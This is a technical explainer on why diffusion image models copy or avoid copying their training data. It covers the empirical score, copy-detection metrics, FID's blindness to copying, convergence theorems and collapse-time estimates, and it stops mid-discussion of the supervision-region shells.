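# Memorization and generalization in diffusion models: selective underfitting and extrapolation beyond the training data

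## Why should a diffusion model copy its training data?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Midjourney, which turn written prompts into pictures. To train such a model, a programmer adds noise to images from a training set and adjusts the network until it recovers the originals as well as it can.

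This training task has an exact solution, but a network that reached it would generate only images from its training set. The models people use mostly generate new images, and researchers studying memorization and generalization in diffusion models are trying to explain why. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a network matches the exact solution on the inputs it receives during training but departs from it on the inputs it receives during generation. Evaluating this explanation or any alternative requires knowing the exact solution and having a way to tell a copy from a new image.

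### Noise, scores and denoisers

Treat an image as a list of $d$ numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and write $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the $N$ images in the training set. Noising an image means shrinking it and adding random numbers:

$$z_t = \alpha_t x_i + \sigma_t \epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a list of $d$ independent draws from a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and the time $t$ runs from 0, a clean image, to 1, pure noise. Song and colleagues use the simplest schedule, $\alpha_t = 1 - t$ and $\sigma_t = t$. Other researchers do not shrink the image and write a noisy input as $x = x_i + \sigma\epsilon$. Dividing $z_t$ by $\alpha_t$ turns the first form into the second, with $\sigma = \sigma_t/\alpha_t$, so the choice makes no substantive difference.

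At any given noise level the noised images have a probability density, high in some parts of the space of possible inputs and low in others. The *score* is the gradient of the logarithm of that density: at each input, an arrow towards more probable inputs. A *denoiser* is a function that takes a noisy input and returns a guess at the clean image. The best possible guess, if one measures by squared error, is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the input, each weighted by its probability. The score $s$ and this best denoiser $D$ are one object in two notations:

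$$s(z,t) = \frac{\alpha_t D(z,t) - z}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

The score points from the noisy input toward the scaled-down guess of the clean image, and its length is the distance between them divided by the noise variance. Some networks predict the clean image, others the noise or the score, and similar linear formulas convert between these outputs.

To generate an image, one draws pure noise and follows the score down to zero noise. The usual recipe is an ordinary differential equation, which Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, write in the unshrunken notation as

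$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = \frac{x - D(x,\sigma)}{\sigma},$$

to be solved from a large $\sigma$ down to a tiny one. A single step from $\sigma$ to a smaller $\sigma'$ moves the input straight towards the current guess and leaves a fraction $\sigma'/\sigma$ of the distance still to cover. Then the network makes a new guess from the new position, and so on. Early guesses are blurry and late ones sharp.

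This equation is called the probability flow ODE. *Minimax Optimality of the Probability Flow ODE for Diffusion Models* (2025) states that if the score is exact and the starting points have the right distribution, then the points at every noise level have the same distribution as the data noised to that level. At zero noise, they have the distribution of the data itself. So the distribution of a perfect sampler's output depends entirely on which data distribution the score belongs to.

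### The exact solution of the training task

The density of all noised images is hard to compute for a large data set, but the density of noised versions of *one* image is a single Gaussian around $\alpha_t x_i$. Its score at $z_t$ is $(\alpha_t x_i - z_t)/\sigma_t^2$, which equals $-\epsilon/\sigma_t$. The training program drew $\epsilon$ itself, so this target costs nothing. *Denoising score matching*, the standard training objective, is the average squared distance between the network's output $s_\theta$ and the target:

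$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left\| s_\theta(\alpha_t x_i + \sigma_t\epsilon,\, t) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma_t}\right\|^2 .$$

The complication is that the same noisy input could have come from any of the $N$ images, and the network sees only the input. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, derive what the best answer is. Their first step is to sort the average by the noisy input $z$ instead of by the image behind it. The contribution of one particular $z$ to the objective is then proportional to

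$$J_z(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(z)\left\| s - \frac{\alpha_t x_i - z}{\sigma_t^2}\right\|^2, \qquad p_i(z) = \mathcal{N}(z;\, \alpha_t x_i,\, \sigma_t^2 I),$$

where $p_i(z)$ is the density with which image $i$ produces $z$, and $s$ is whatever the network outputs there. If the network is flexible enough to choose its output at each $z$ separately, one can minimize each $J_z$ on its own. And $J_z$ is just a weighted sum of squared distances to $N$ fixed targets. Setting its gradient to zero gives the weighted mean of the targets:

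$$s_\star(z,t) = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\left[\alpha_t \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(z,t)\, x_i - z\right], \qquad w_i(z,t) = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\|z-\alpha_t x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\left(-\|z-\alpha_t x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)} .$$

The weights are a softmax of the negative squared distances (positive numbers that sum to one, with exponentially more weight on larger inputs). If someone picks a training image at random, adds noise to it and shows you only $z$, then $w_i$ is the probability that the image was $x_i$, which is why the weights are called *posterior weights*. Comparing $s_\star$ with the formula that links scores to denoisers shows that the best denoiser is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, an average of the training images in which those nearer to $z$ count for more.

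No other function achieves as low a loss as $s_\star$. At each $z$, the loss is a sum of squares with positive coefficients, because a Gaussian density is positive everywhere, even far from the data. Such a sum has a single minimum, so the loss determines the function's value at every $z$. The function $s_\star$ is also the gradient of the logarithm of $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(z)$, the density of the noised training set. Researchers therefore call it the *empirical score*, as opposed to the *population score*, which is the score of the distribution that the training images came from.

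Expanding the square around $s_\star$ makes the cross term vanish, because $s_\star$ is the weighted mean of the targets, and the objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left\| s_\theta(z,t) - s_\star(z,t)\right\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

with $z$ running over noised training images. Training a diffusion model thus means pulling the network towards the empirical score, even though no line of the training code ever computes it. The constant is the scatter of the targets around their mean, and no network can reduce it. That is why, as Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out, the training loss never reaches zero, even for a model that has memorized everything.

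Gu and colleagues caution that the problem is convex in the network's outputs but very far from convex in its parameters. A given network may be unable to represent $s_\star$, or training may converge to a different function. The derivation identifies the function that minimizes the objective, but whether gradient descent on an actual network reaches it is an empirical question.

### Two points on a line

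The smallest interesting training set has two examples, each a single number: $+1$ and $-1$. Take the unshrunken notation and a noisy input $x$. The squared distances are $x^2 - 2x + 1$ and $x^2 + 2x + 1$. The parts they share cancel in the softmax, which leaves weights proportional to $e^{x/\sigma^2}$ and $e^{-x/\sigma^2}$. The empirical denoiser is the first weight minus the second:

$$D(x,\sigma) = \frac{e^{x/\sigma^2} - e^{-x/\sigma^2}}{e^{x/\sigma^2} + e^{-x/\sigma^2}} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

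Suppose the two examples were random draws from a standard bell curve. Someone who knew the bell curve would use the population denoiser, $x/(1+\sigma^2)$. At $x = 0.3$, the two denoisers compare as follows.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Posterior weight on $+1$ | Empirical denoiser | Population denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.24 |

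With a lot of noise, an input of 0.3 gives almost no information about which example it came from, so both denoisers return a value close to the midpoint. The same holds for images, where the ideal denoiser's output approaches the mean of the data set as noise increases, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022). With little noise, the two denoisers give different results. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the empirical denoiser puts most of the weight on $+1$, because $+1$ and $-1$ are the only possible examples, and the sampling path moves right. The population denoiser returns 0.24, which hardly moves the input.

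Under the population denoiser, $x$ therefore shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, so different starting points end at different values, which together fill out the bell curve. Under the empirical denoiser, almost every path ends at $+1$ or $-1$. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) analyzes the same two-point data set and describes the moment when a path commits to one point as a bifurcation, where one resting position is replaced by two. In the formula above, this happens at $\sigma = 1$. Below that level, the slope of the tanh at zero exceeds one, so inputs near the midpoint move away from it.

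### Copying in theory and in practice

The same holds for a million images as for two numbers. A perfectly trained diffusion model learns the empirical score, which is the exact score of the noised training set, so a sampler that follows it to zero noise can only reproduce training examples.

Diffusion models trained in practice usually don't copy their training data. Gu and colleagues trained EDM, a strong image model, on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They checked 10,000 generated images and found no copies at any stage of training. But a network can come close to the exact solution. When they cut the training set to 1,000 pictures and trained for ten times the usual number of passes through the data, over 90% of the generated images were copies. Dodson and colleagues found almost the same contrast using 256 samples per model,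 with 92.2% copies after training on 1,000 pictures and none after training on 50,000.

Large public models occasionally copy their training images, and this first drew wide attention to the subject. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most heavily duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, generated 500 pictures for each, and found about a hundred near-copies among the 175 million results. Removing duplicates does not fully prevent copying. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) recovered training images from later systems, including some whose makers had de-duplicated the data. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that such searches have relied heavily on outside help, such as known captions, access to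 the training set or filtering on a huge scale. Because both 2023 studies searched for the worst case, they establish that deployed models copy but give little indication of how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

An image classifier can fit every label in its training set and still label new images well, which is called benign overfitting. But a diffusion model that fits its training set perfectly everywhere can't generate anything new. In *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues conclude from their experiments that memorization and generalization are mutually exclusive, which they call a dichotomy.

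That wording obscures a problem, because a model can avoid memorizing and still generate bad images. Marion and Wu distinguish two properties that the word "generalization" tends to combine, and a model needs both to generalize. *Novelty* is the absence of copies. *Fidelity* is how closely the generated images match the true data distribution, in quality and in variety. A model that outputs pure static has perfect novelty but no fidelity, while one that reproduces its training set has high fidelity but no novelty. Explaining why a network misses the empirical score accounts for novelty at best, because most ways of missing it produce bad images.

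Fidelity presupposes a true distribution, but Song and colleagues note that this notion is ill-defined for images. Nobody can write down the distribution of all photographs of dogs, for example, so in practice researchers compare generated images with a finite collection of real ones.

### Telling a copy from a new image

Near-copies rarely match pixel for pixel, so counting them requires a distance measure and a cut-off. Plain pixel distance is a bad measure. Nasr and colleagues marked a generated CIFAR-10 image as a copy if it was within a small fixed distance of any training image, and nearly all the images they marked showed blue sky or green landscape. On their scale from 0 to 1, one picture of sky was only 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it was about as close to many others. A genuine copy was slightly further from its original, at 0.07, but more than 0.2 from almost every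 other training image.

They therefore asked whether the nearest training image is *abnormally* near. Their calibrated distance divides the distance to the nearest training image by the average distance to the 50 nearest, times a constant of one half. By this measure they found copies of 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, 2.5% of the collection, among roughly a million pictures from sixteen models. Song and colleagues use a variant with squared distances and without the constant:

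$$\frac{\|x - x^{(1)}\|^2}{\frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}\|x - x^{(k)}\|^2},$$

where $x$ is now the generated image and $x^{(k)}$ its $k$-th nearest training image. A value near 0 indicates a copy and a value near 1 a new image. Their description of the metric gives no cut-off between the two. Squaring also pushes every ratio towards zero, so one can't carry a threshold over from one version to the other.

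The most common test is simpler. A generated image counts as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The test comes from Yoon and colleagues. Gu and colleagues adopted it, saying that the factor of one third agrees with human judgement of what looks like a copy, and *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (November 2026) still used it. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry and Cyclic Denoising* (2026) states explicitly that a copy need not be an exact match under this test.

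The rule can mistake new samples for copies. On the line with training points at $+1$ and $-1$, every output between 0.5 and 2 counts as a copy of $+1$, and likewise on the other side. If the true distribution is the standard bell curve, about 57% of new draws from it would count as copies. This error is much less likely with images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and in so many dimensions a new picture tends to be about equally far from its nearest few neighbours, which keeps the ratio well above a third. The rule can also miss real copies, which is a more serious concern. If the training set holds two near-identical versions of a picture, a copy of it is about equally close to both, so the ratio is near one and the rule misses it. CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates. The calibrated ratio averages over 50 neighbours, so an occasional pair affects it less.

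The one-third cut-off is arbitrary. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports copying at five cut-offs from one sixth to two thirds. A separate convention, which can also use one third, determines when a whole *model* has begun to memorize. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2026) sets that point where a third of the samples are copies, acknowledges that memorization "has no unique operational definition", and finds the same trends with a sixth and a twelfth. Percentages from different tests are not on the same scale, so only trends like these can be compared between papers.

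All these measures work on pixels or something close to them, so they miss cases where a model combines a figure from one training image with the background of another. *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (2024) calls this reconstructive memory and recommends comparing images by their features in SSCD, a neural network built to detect copies. Marion and Wu also use SSCD, and count a generated image as a copy when its cosine similarity to some training image (1 for identical directions in feature space) exceeds 0.6. Nasr and colleagues instead tried distances in CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, but could not reliably identify copied CIFAR-10 images with them.

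### Why the usual quality score misses copying

For fidelity, nearly everyone reports the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. One passes the generated images and a reference set of real images through Inception, an image classifier, and records 2,048 feature values for each picture. Then one summarizes each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and computes

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right),$$

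with $g$ for generated and $r$ for reference. Lower is better. The score penalizes ugly images and also a lack of variety, since either one distorts the statistics.

Copying training images does not worsen a model's FID. Gu and colleagues observe that models which reproduce a large share of their training data have close to the best attainable FID, as one would expect when the reference images are the ones being copied. Scoring against held-out images does not solve the problem. Marion and Wu tracked FID against both training and test images while their CIFAR-10 models went from generating new pictures to generating copies, and the two scores stayed nearly equal throughout. The training and test images are close in distribution, so generated images that are close in distribution to one set are also close to the other. A low FID is therefore not evidence of novelty, and a claim that a model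 generalizes also needs support from one of the copying tests.

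## When does the exact training score lead back to a training image?

With the two training examples again at $+1$ and $-1$, a sampler that follows their empirical score without error ends at the example whose sign matches its starting position. By symmetry, a path that starts at 0 stays there. Two solutions of the sampling equation can't cross, so a path that starts to the right of 0 stays on the right and ends at $+1$.

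The midpoint is an exception, but an unstable one. Close to 0 the empirical denoiser $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$ is nearly $x/\sigma^2$, and with that replacement the sampling equation has the solution

$$x(\sigma) = x(1)\,\sigma\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

A path that is one millionth to the right of the midpoint at $\sigma = 1$ is about 0.03 to the right of it by $\sigma = 0.2$, and it then moves toward $+1$. Near the end, the denoiser returns almost exactly 1, so the path's distance from $+1$ shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$.

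### Convergence for any finite training set

In *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for any number of examples in any number of dimensions. They assume that the training examples are all distinct, that the sampler follows the ordinary differential equation with the exact empirical score, and that the noise follows one of two standard schedules, only one of which shrinks the image.

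Their theorem divides the input space into Voronoi cells, each containing the inputs nearer to one training example than to any other. From any starting point, the equation has exactly one solution, which eventually stays within a fixed distance of the origin. As the noise goes to zero, the solution can settle only inside a cell or on a border between cells. If it settles inside a cell, it settles at the training example, and its distance from that example is at most a constant times $\sigma$.

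The proof depends on how fast the posterior weights concentrate. Suppose the input is inside the cell of example $i$, and its squared distance to every other example exceeds its squared distance to $x_i$ by at least $\delta^2$. Then every other example has a posterior weight below $\exp(-\delta^2/2\sigma^2)$. With 50,000 examples, the nearest one has more than 99.9% of the weight once $\sigma$ falls to $\delta/6$. From then on, the denoiser returns something very close to $x_i$, and the direction of motion points inward everywhere on the edge of this slightly shrunken cell, so the path can't leave. In simulations with 20 training points in the plane, Baptista and colleagues found that 30 random paths approached their endpoints at the predicted rate. Several first moved toward the bulk of the data and only later turned toward a single point.

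Paths that start on a border between cells can end away from any training point. For example, with two training points in the plane at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, a starting point on the vertical axis is equally far from both. Each training point then has weight one half, so the denoiser returns the origin, and the path runs straight along the axis to the origin, which is not a training example. With four training points at equal distances from the origin, most simulated paths ended at a training point. A few stayed on the borders, and some of these ended at the average of two neighbouring points.

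Baptista and colleagues conjecture that a random start leads to such an endpoint with probability zero, but their theorem does not establish it. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) establish it in *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics via Data Geometry and Denoisers*. They study flow matching, a family of generators whose sampling equation is the same as the one above when written in terms of $\sigma$. They prove that almost every starting point leads to a definite endpoint and that the endpoints have exactly the distribution of the training data. A finite training set puts probability only on its examples, so a path that starts from Gaussian noise ends on one of them with probability one. The sampler therefore returns each of $N$ distinct images equally often, and it returns an image with twenty copies in the training set twenty times as often as an image with one.

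Some samplers add fresh random noise at each step. If they use the exact score and start from the right distribution, their samples have the same distribution at every noise level as the deterministic sampler's, so they also end on training examples.

### From the average image to a single one

The empirical denoiser can only return points in the convex hull of the training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Wan and colleagues show that a path outside this hull approaches it at least as fast as $\sigma$ falls. They divide the path into three stages.

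At first the noise is so strong that all the posterior weights are nearly equal, and the path moves toward the mean of the data. Later it moves toward a local cluster. For this stage, Wan and colleagues consider a cluster of diameter $D$ whose hull is more than $2D$ from all other data. They prove that once the noise is low enough, a path that comes within somewhat less than $D/2$ of the hull stays near it and ends in it. Real images seldom form such separate clusters, but they observe that paths still move toward dense regions when clusters overlap. In the final stage the path converges to a single training example. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates the sequence with six training points on a line in two clusters. It marks the time when a path's eventual cluster reaches a posterior probability of 0.95, and the later time when its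 eventual training point does.

For the final stage, Wan and colleagues calculate a noise level for each training image below which capture is certain. Let $r_i$ be the distance from image $i$ to its nearest neighbour in the training set, $R$ the largest distance between any two images, $a_i$ the share of the training set that consists of copies of image $i$, and $\epsilon$ a chosen margin. If the path is inside the cell of image $i$ by that margin, it stays there and ends at the image whenever the noise is below

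$$\sigma_i = \frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt{\log C_i}}, \qquad C_i = \frac{2 r_i R}{r_i^2 - \epsilon^2}\sqrt{\frac{1-a_i}{a_i}} ,$$

provided $C_i$ is greater than one (otherwise any noise level will do). An isolated image has a large $r_i$ and a duplicated image has a large $a_i$. Either makes $C_i$ smaller and $\sigma_i$ larger, so these images capture paths earlier. Wan and colleagues offer this as the explanation for the finding that diffusion models copy duplicated images more often.

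The formula correctly predicts that duplicating an image raises its threshold, but the effect is small. On CIFAR-10 with a margin of 1, the average $\sigma_i$ is about 0.17, which the EDM sampler reaches in the last quarter of its steps. For an image with that threshold, a hundred copies instead of one would raise $\sigma_i$ only to about 0.20, because $a_i$ enters the formula through a logarithm. The formula guarantees capture below $\sigma_i$, but capture can happen at much higher noise.

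Wan and colleagues extend the guarantee to learned denoisers. Suppose a smooth denoiser differs from the empirical one by at most $\phi(\sigma)$ at every input, and $\phi(\sigma)$ goes to zero with the noise. Then at low enough noise, any path that is inside a training image's cell by the chosen margin again ends at that image. They conclude that for a model to generalize, its denoiser must generalize near the end of sampling, moving a slightly noisy input to the nearest plausible image instead of the nearest training image. The condition is demanding because the two denoisers must agree this closely at every input, which training does not directly ensure. The result does not cover the case where they agree only in some places.

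### The noise level at which one image takes over

The convergence theorems establish where a path ends, but not when the empirical denoiser stops averaging and begins to return one image. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) use methods from statistical physics to answer this for high-dimensional data. Their *collapse time* is the point in sampling after which a single training example dominates the empirical score.

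The simplest case is isotropic Gaussian data, where each of the $d$ coordinates is an independent draw with variance 1. Noise the first training example to get $x = x_1 + \sigma\epsilon$ and compare the terms in its posterior weights. The true source contributes $\exp(-\|\epsilon\|^2/2)$, which is about $e^{-d/2}$ because $\|\epsilon\|^2$ is close to $d$. For the other examples, replace the sum by $N$ times its average over the data distribution. That average is $(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}$ times the density of the noised population at $x$. The noised population is a Gaussian with variance $1+\sigma^2$ per coordinate, so at a typical input its density is about $(2\pi(1+\sigma^2))^{-d/2}e^{-d/2}$. Dividing one contribution by the other gives

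$$\frac{\text{all other examples}}{\text{true source}} \approx N\left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-d/2}.$$

The ratio passes through one, and the source takes over, when

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right) = \frac{\log N}{d}.$$

Replacing the sum by its average can be inaccurate, since a few unusually close examples can contribute most of a sum of exponentials. Biroli and colleagues handle this by treating the examples as energy levels in the random energy model, which physicists use to study how a liquid freezes into a glass. An appendix to George, Veiga and Macris (2025), *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data*, shows that the replacement holds down to the collapse time, which is as far as the derivation needs it.

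Biroli and colleagues also derive the same formula by comparing volumes. In high dimensions, a noised training example almost always lies close to a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ around the original. At low noise, the $N$ balls enclosed by these spheres are separate, and the true distribution also puts probability in the gaps between them. The balls grow with the noise, and collapse corresponds to the noise level at which their total volume equals the volume that the noised population occupies. For non-Gaussian data, the entropy of the noised population measures the population's volume.

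ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs, and many image models work with a compressed version of 4,096 numbers per picture. Put $N = 1{,}280{,}000$ and $d = 4096$ into the formula:

$$\frac{\log N}{d} = \frac{14.06}{4096} = 0.00343, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{e^{0.00687}-1} \approx 145, \qquad \sigma \approx 12 .$$

On the schedule with $\alpha_t = 1-t$ and $\sigma_t = t$, a single training example begins to dominate the score at $t = 12/13 \approx 0.92$, when the sampler has covered only about 8% of the way from pure noise to a clean image.

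The posterior can concentrate on one image among a million even when the noise has twelve times the standard deviation of the data, because each of the 4,096 coordinates carries a tiny amount of information about the source and these amounts add up. When the noise is strong, the formula reduces to $\sigma \approx \sqrt{d/(2\log N)}$. Collapse therefore happens earlier in sampling as the dimension grows, and extra data delay it only slightly because $N$ enters through a logarithm. With a thousand times as many images, the collapse level in the example would fall from 12 to about 10.

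The switch is perfectly sharp only in the limit where $d$ goes to infinity and $(\log N)/d$ stays fixed. At finite $d$, the logarithm of the ratio above varies between inputs with a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{d}/\sigma$, which is about 5 here. Within one standard deviation either way, the switch happens at noise levels from about 10 to 15, or $t$ from 0.91 to 0.94.

With the deterministic sampler, the starting noise fixes which image comes out. The collapse time only marks the point after which the denoiser's output is essentially that image.

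Collapse is the second of two transitions that Biroli and colleagues describe. If the data fall into two broad classes, a path at first heads toward neither. Its class becomes fixed at a point they call speciation, when the variance of the noise falls to about the variance of the data along their main direction. Between speciation and collapse, the empirical score agrees with the population score to leading order on typical inputs, so the path develops features of its class without approaching any particular example. Biroli and colleagues infer that early errors in the score could produce good images in the wrong proportions, whereas late errors can prevent collapse. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derives the same regimes and criteria for data made of discrete symbols instead of continuous numbers.

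Biroli and colleagues also tested the collapse formula on real images. They trained networks on 2,000 ImageNet pictures of pandas and seashores, at two resolutions, and on 200 pictures from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. They kept the training sets small because with more images the networks could not represent the exact score at low noise. Partway through sampling, they copied the current input, continued from both copies with independent noise, and recorded how often the two runs ended on the same training image. They also recorded when the nearest training image last changed. The two measurements agreed with each other and with the prediction from entropy. This supports the theory for networks that memorize, but it is not evidence that a network trained on all of ImageNet collapses at $t = 0.92$.

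### What fewer effective dimensions change

In real images, neighbouring pixels are similar, and most of the variation lies in a limited number of directions. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) derive a more general criterion that accounts for this in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*. They show that for large, high-dimensional data sets, collapse occurs when the mutual information between a clean image and its noisy version reaches $\log N$. Mutual information measures how much the noisy version reduces the uncertainty about the clean one.

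Above the collapse level, the entropy of the posterior weights is $\log N$ minus the mutual information, and one can read its exponential as the number of candidate images that remain. In the isotropic ImageNet example, about 356,000 of the 1.28 million images remain at $\sigma = 40$, about 7,700 at $\sigma = 20$, and one near $\sigma = 12$.

For Gaussian data with variance $\lambda_k$ along its $k$-th principal direction, the criterion becomes

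$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\log\!\left(1+\frac{\lambda_k}{\sigma^2}\right) = \log N .$$

Directions in which the data vary much less than the noise add almost nothing to the sum. Among all distributions with the same variances and correlations, the Gaussian has the highest mutual information, so this equation gives an upper limit on the collapse noise of real data. The limit is highest in the isotropic case, so no data set with an average variance of 1 per coordinate can collapse at noise above the isotropic limit.

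George and colleagues work out the case where the data lie on a flat $p$-dimensional surface in $d$-dimensional space. If the variance along each of the $p$ directions is 1, the formula for isotropic data still holds with $p$ in place of $d$. But rescaling the data to an average variance of 1 per coordinate gives a total variance of $d$, and so a variance of $d/p$ in each of the $p$ directions. The two conventions give very different noise levels for 1.28 million examples.

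| Directions in which the data vary | Collapse noise, variance 1 per direction | Collapse noise, total variance 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 400 | 3.7 | 11.9 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 11.2 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 5.1 |

Low dimension lowers the collapse noise relative to the spread of the data in each direction. With 100 directions and a total variance of 4,096, each direction has a standard deviation of 6.4, and collapse occurs at 1.8 times that instead of 12 times. This would make little difference to a sampler that runs on the rescaled data, because the collapse level falls only from 12.0 to 11.2. So 12 is an upper limit for ImageNet, and the true level depends on both the number of directions and how unevenly the variance is distributed among them.

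Image variance falls off gradually, roughly as a power of spatial frequency, without a clean cut-off, so the number of effective dimensions depends on the noise level. *Losing dimensions* (2024) finds that memorization on low-dimensional data is also gradual. As training data become scarce, a model loses its ability to vary in one independent direction after another.

### How many examples would it take?

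Solving the isotropic formula for $N$ gives the number of examples needed to postpone collapse to a chosen noise level:

$$N = \left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

The number of training images needed grows exponentially with the dimension. With 4,096 coordinates, postponing collapse to $\sigma = 1$, where noise and data have equal variance, takes $2^{2048}$ images, or about $10^{616}$. The growth is exponential because the balls around the training examples have to fill the region occupied by the noised population, and that region's volume exceeds a single ball's by a factor of $1+1/\sigma^2$ for every two dimensions.

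Even that many images would only delay the copying, because at any finite $N$ one example dominates the score once the noise is low enough. But with a training set that large, one could stop the sampler just before collapse, when the remaining noise would be too slight to matter.

George and colleagues conclude that for low-dimensional data, the required number of examples grows exponentially with $p$ instead of $d$. This greatly reduces the number required, but it is still impractical unless $p$ is very small. Postponing collapse to a tenth of the data's standard deviation in each direction takes about ten billion examples for $p = 10$ and about $10^{100}$ for $p = 100$. Hunt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from experiments, citing seven earlier studies in which models that use the exact empirical score fail to generalize on data of realistic dimension.

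Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving memorization in empirical diffusion model for manifold data in high-dimensional spaces*, propose a different way to avoid memorization, which keeps the empirical score but changes the sampler. Their sampler stops at a small positive noise level and then moves to the denoiser's output in one step. The result is a weighted average of training examples near the stopping point. It is new as long as more than one example has appreciable weight, so the sampler must stop before the weight collapses onto a single example.

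Lyu and colleagues prove that if the data lie on a smooth curved surface with $p$ dimensions, the distance between the distribution of these outputs and the true distribution shrinks like $N^{-2/(p+4)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. They measure distance by how far, on average, one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between the training set and the true distribution shrinks like $N^{-1/p}$, which is slower when $p$ is at least 5. Neither rate depends on the dimension $d$ of the surrounding space.

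The exact empirical score can therefore produce new samples if the exact sampler is replaced. The illustration uses 70 training points on a circle, where the average of a few neighbours lies close to the circle. Photographs are much sparser, and the average of two pictures of different dogs looks like a double exposure. The rates reflect this difficulty. With 1.28 million examples on a 20-dimensional surface, and ignoring constants, they are 0.31 for the averaged outputs and 0.50 for the training set.

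## Where is the model trained, and where is it queried?

The convergence theorems concern a sampler whose score is right, or nearly right, at every input it could receive. Training, however, compares the network's output with a target only at noised training images. Song and colleagues call the part of input space where these images fall with high probability the *supervision region*, and the part where the model is queried during generation the *extrapolation region*. Their explanation of novelty depends on these regions being different.

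### The shell around each training image

The distance from a noised training image $z_t = \alpha_t x_i + \sigma_t\epsilon$ to the shrunken original $\alpha_t x_i$ is $\sigma_t\|\epsilon\|$. The squared length $\|\epsilon\|^2$ is a sum of $d$ independent squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. Taking the square root gives

$$\|\epsilon\| \approx \sqrt{d} + \frac{g}{\sqrt{2}},$$

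where $g$ is roughly a draw from a standard bell curve. The typical distance grows with the dimension, but its spread does not. For ImageNet pictures compressed to 4,096 numbers, a noised copy lies about $64\sigma_t$ from its original, give or take $0.7\sigma_t$. At $t = 0.5$, that means a distance of 32, and nearly all copies are within one unit of it.

So the noised copies of an image occupy a thin shell. The Gaussian density is highest at the centre, but almost no copies land there because the volume at radius $r$ grows like $r^{4095}$. This growth outweighs the fall in density until $r$ is close to $64\sigma_t$. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wright, 2026) takes the shell to be $3\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ thick, which is three standard deviations of the distance on either side of its typical value.

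Song and colleagues define the supervision region as the union of these shells, but their proposition is too weak to show that the shells are thin. It states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a noised training image's distance from the shell's centre differs from the radius $\sigma_t\sqrt{d}$ by at most $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ times that radius. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $d = 4096$, this tolerance is $111\sigma_t$, which exceeds the radius of $64\sigma_t$, so the shell becomes a solid ball of radius $175\sigma_t$, centre included. The shell also becomes a solid ball for any other $\delta$ below $1/e$, or about 37%. The proposition is true, but its tolerance is larger than necessary by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$.

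Dodson and colleagues adopt the shells and replace the tolerance with what they call a "theoretically tighter bound", a standard inequality for sums of squared Gaussians:

$$\sqrt{d - 2\sqrt{cd}} \;\le\; \|\epsilon\| \;\le\; \sqrt{d + 2\sqrt{cd} + 2c} \quad\text{with probability at least } 1 - 2e^{-c}.$$

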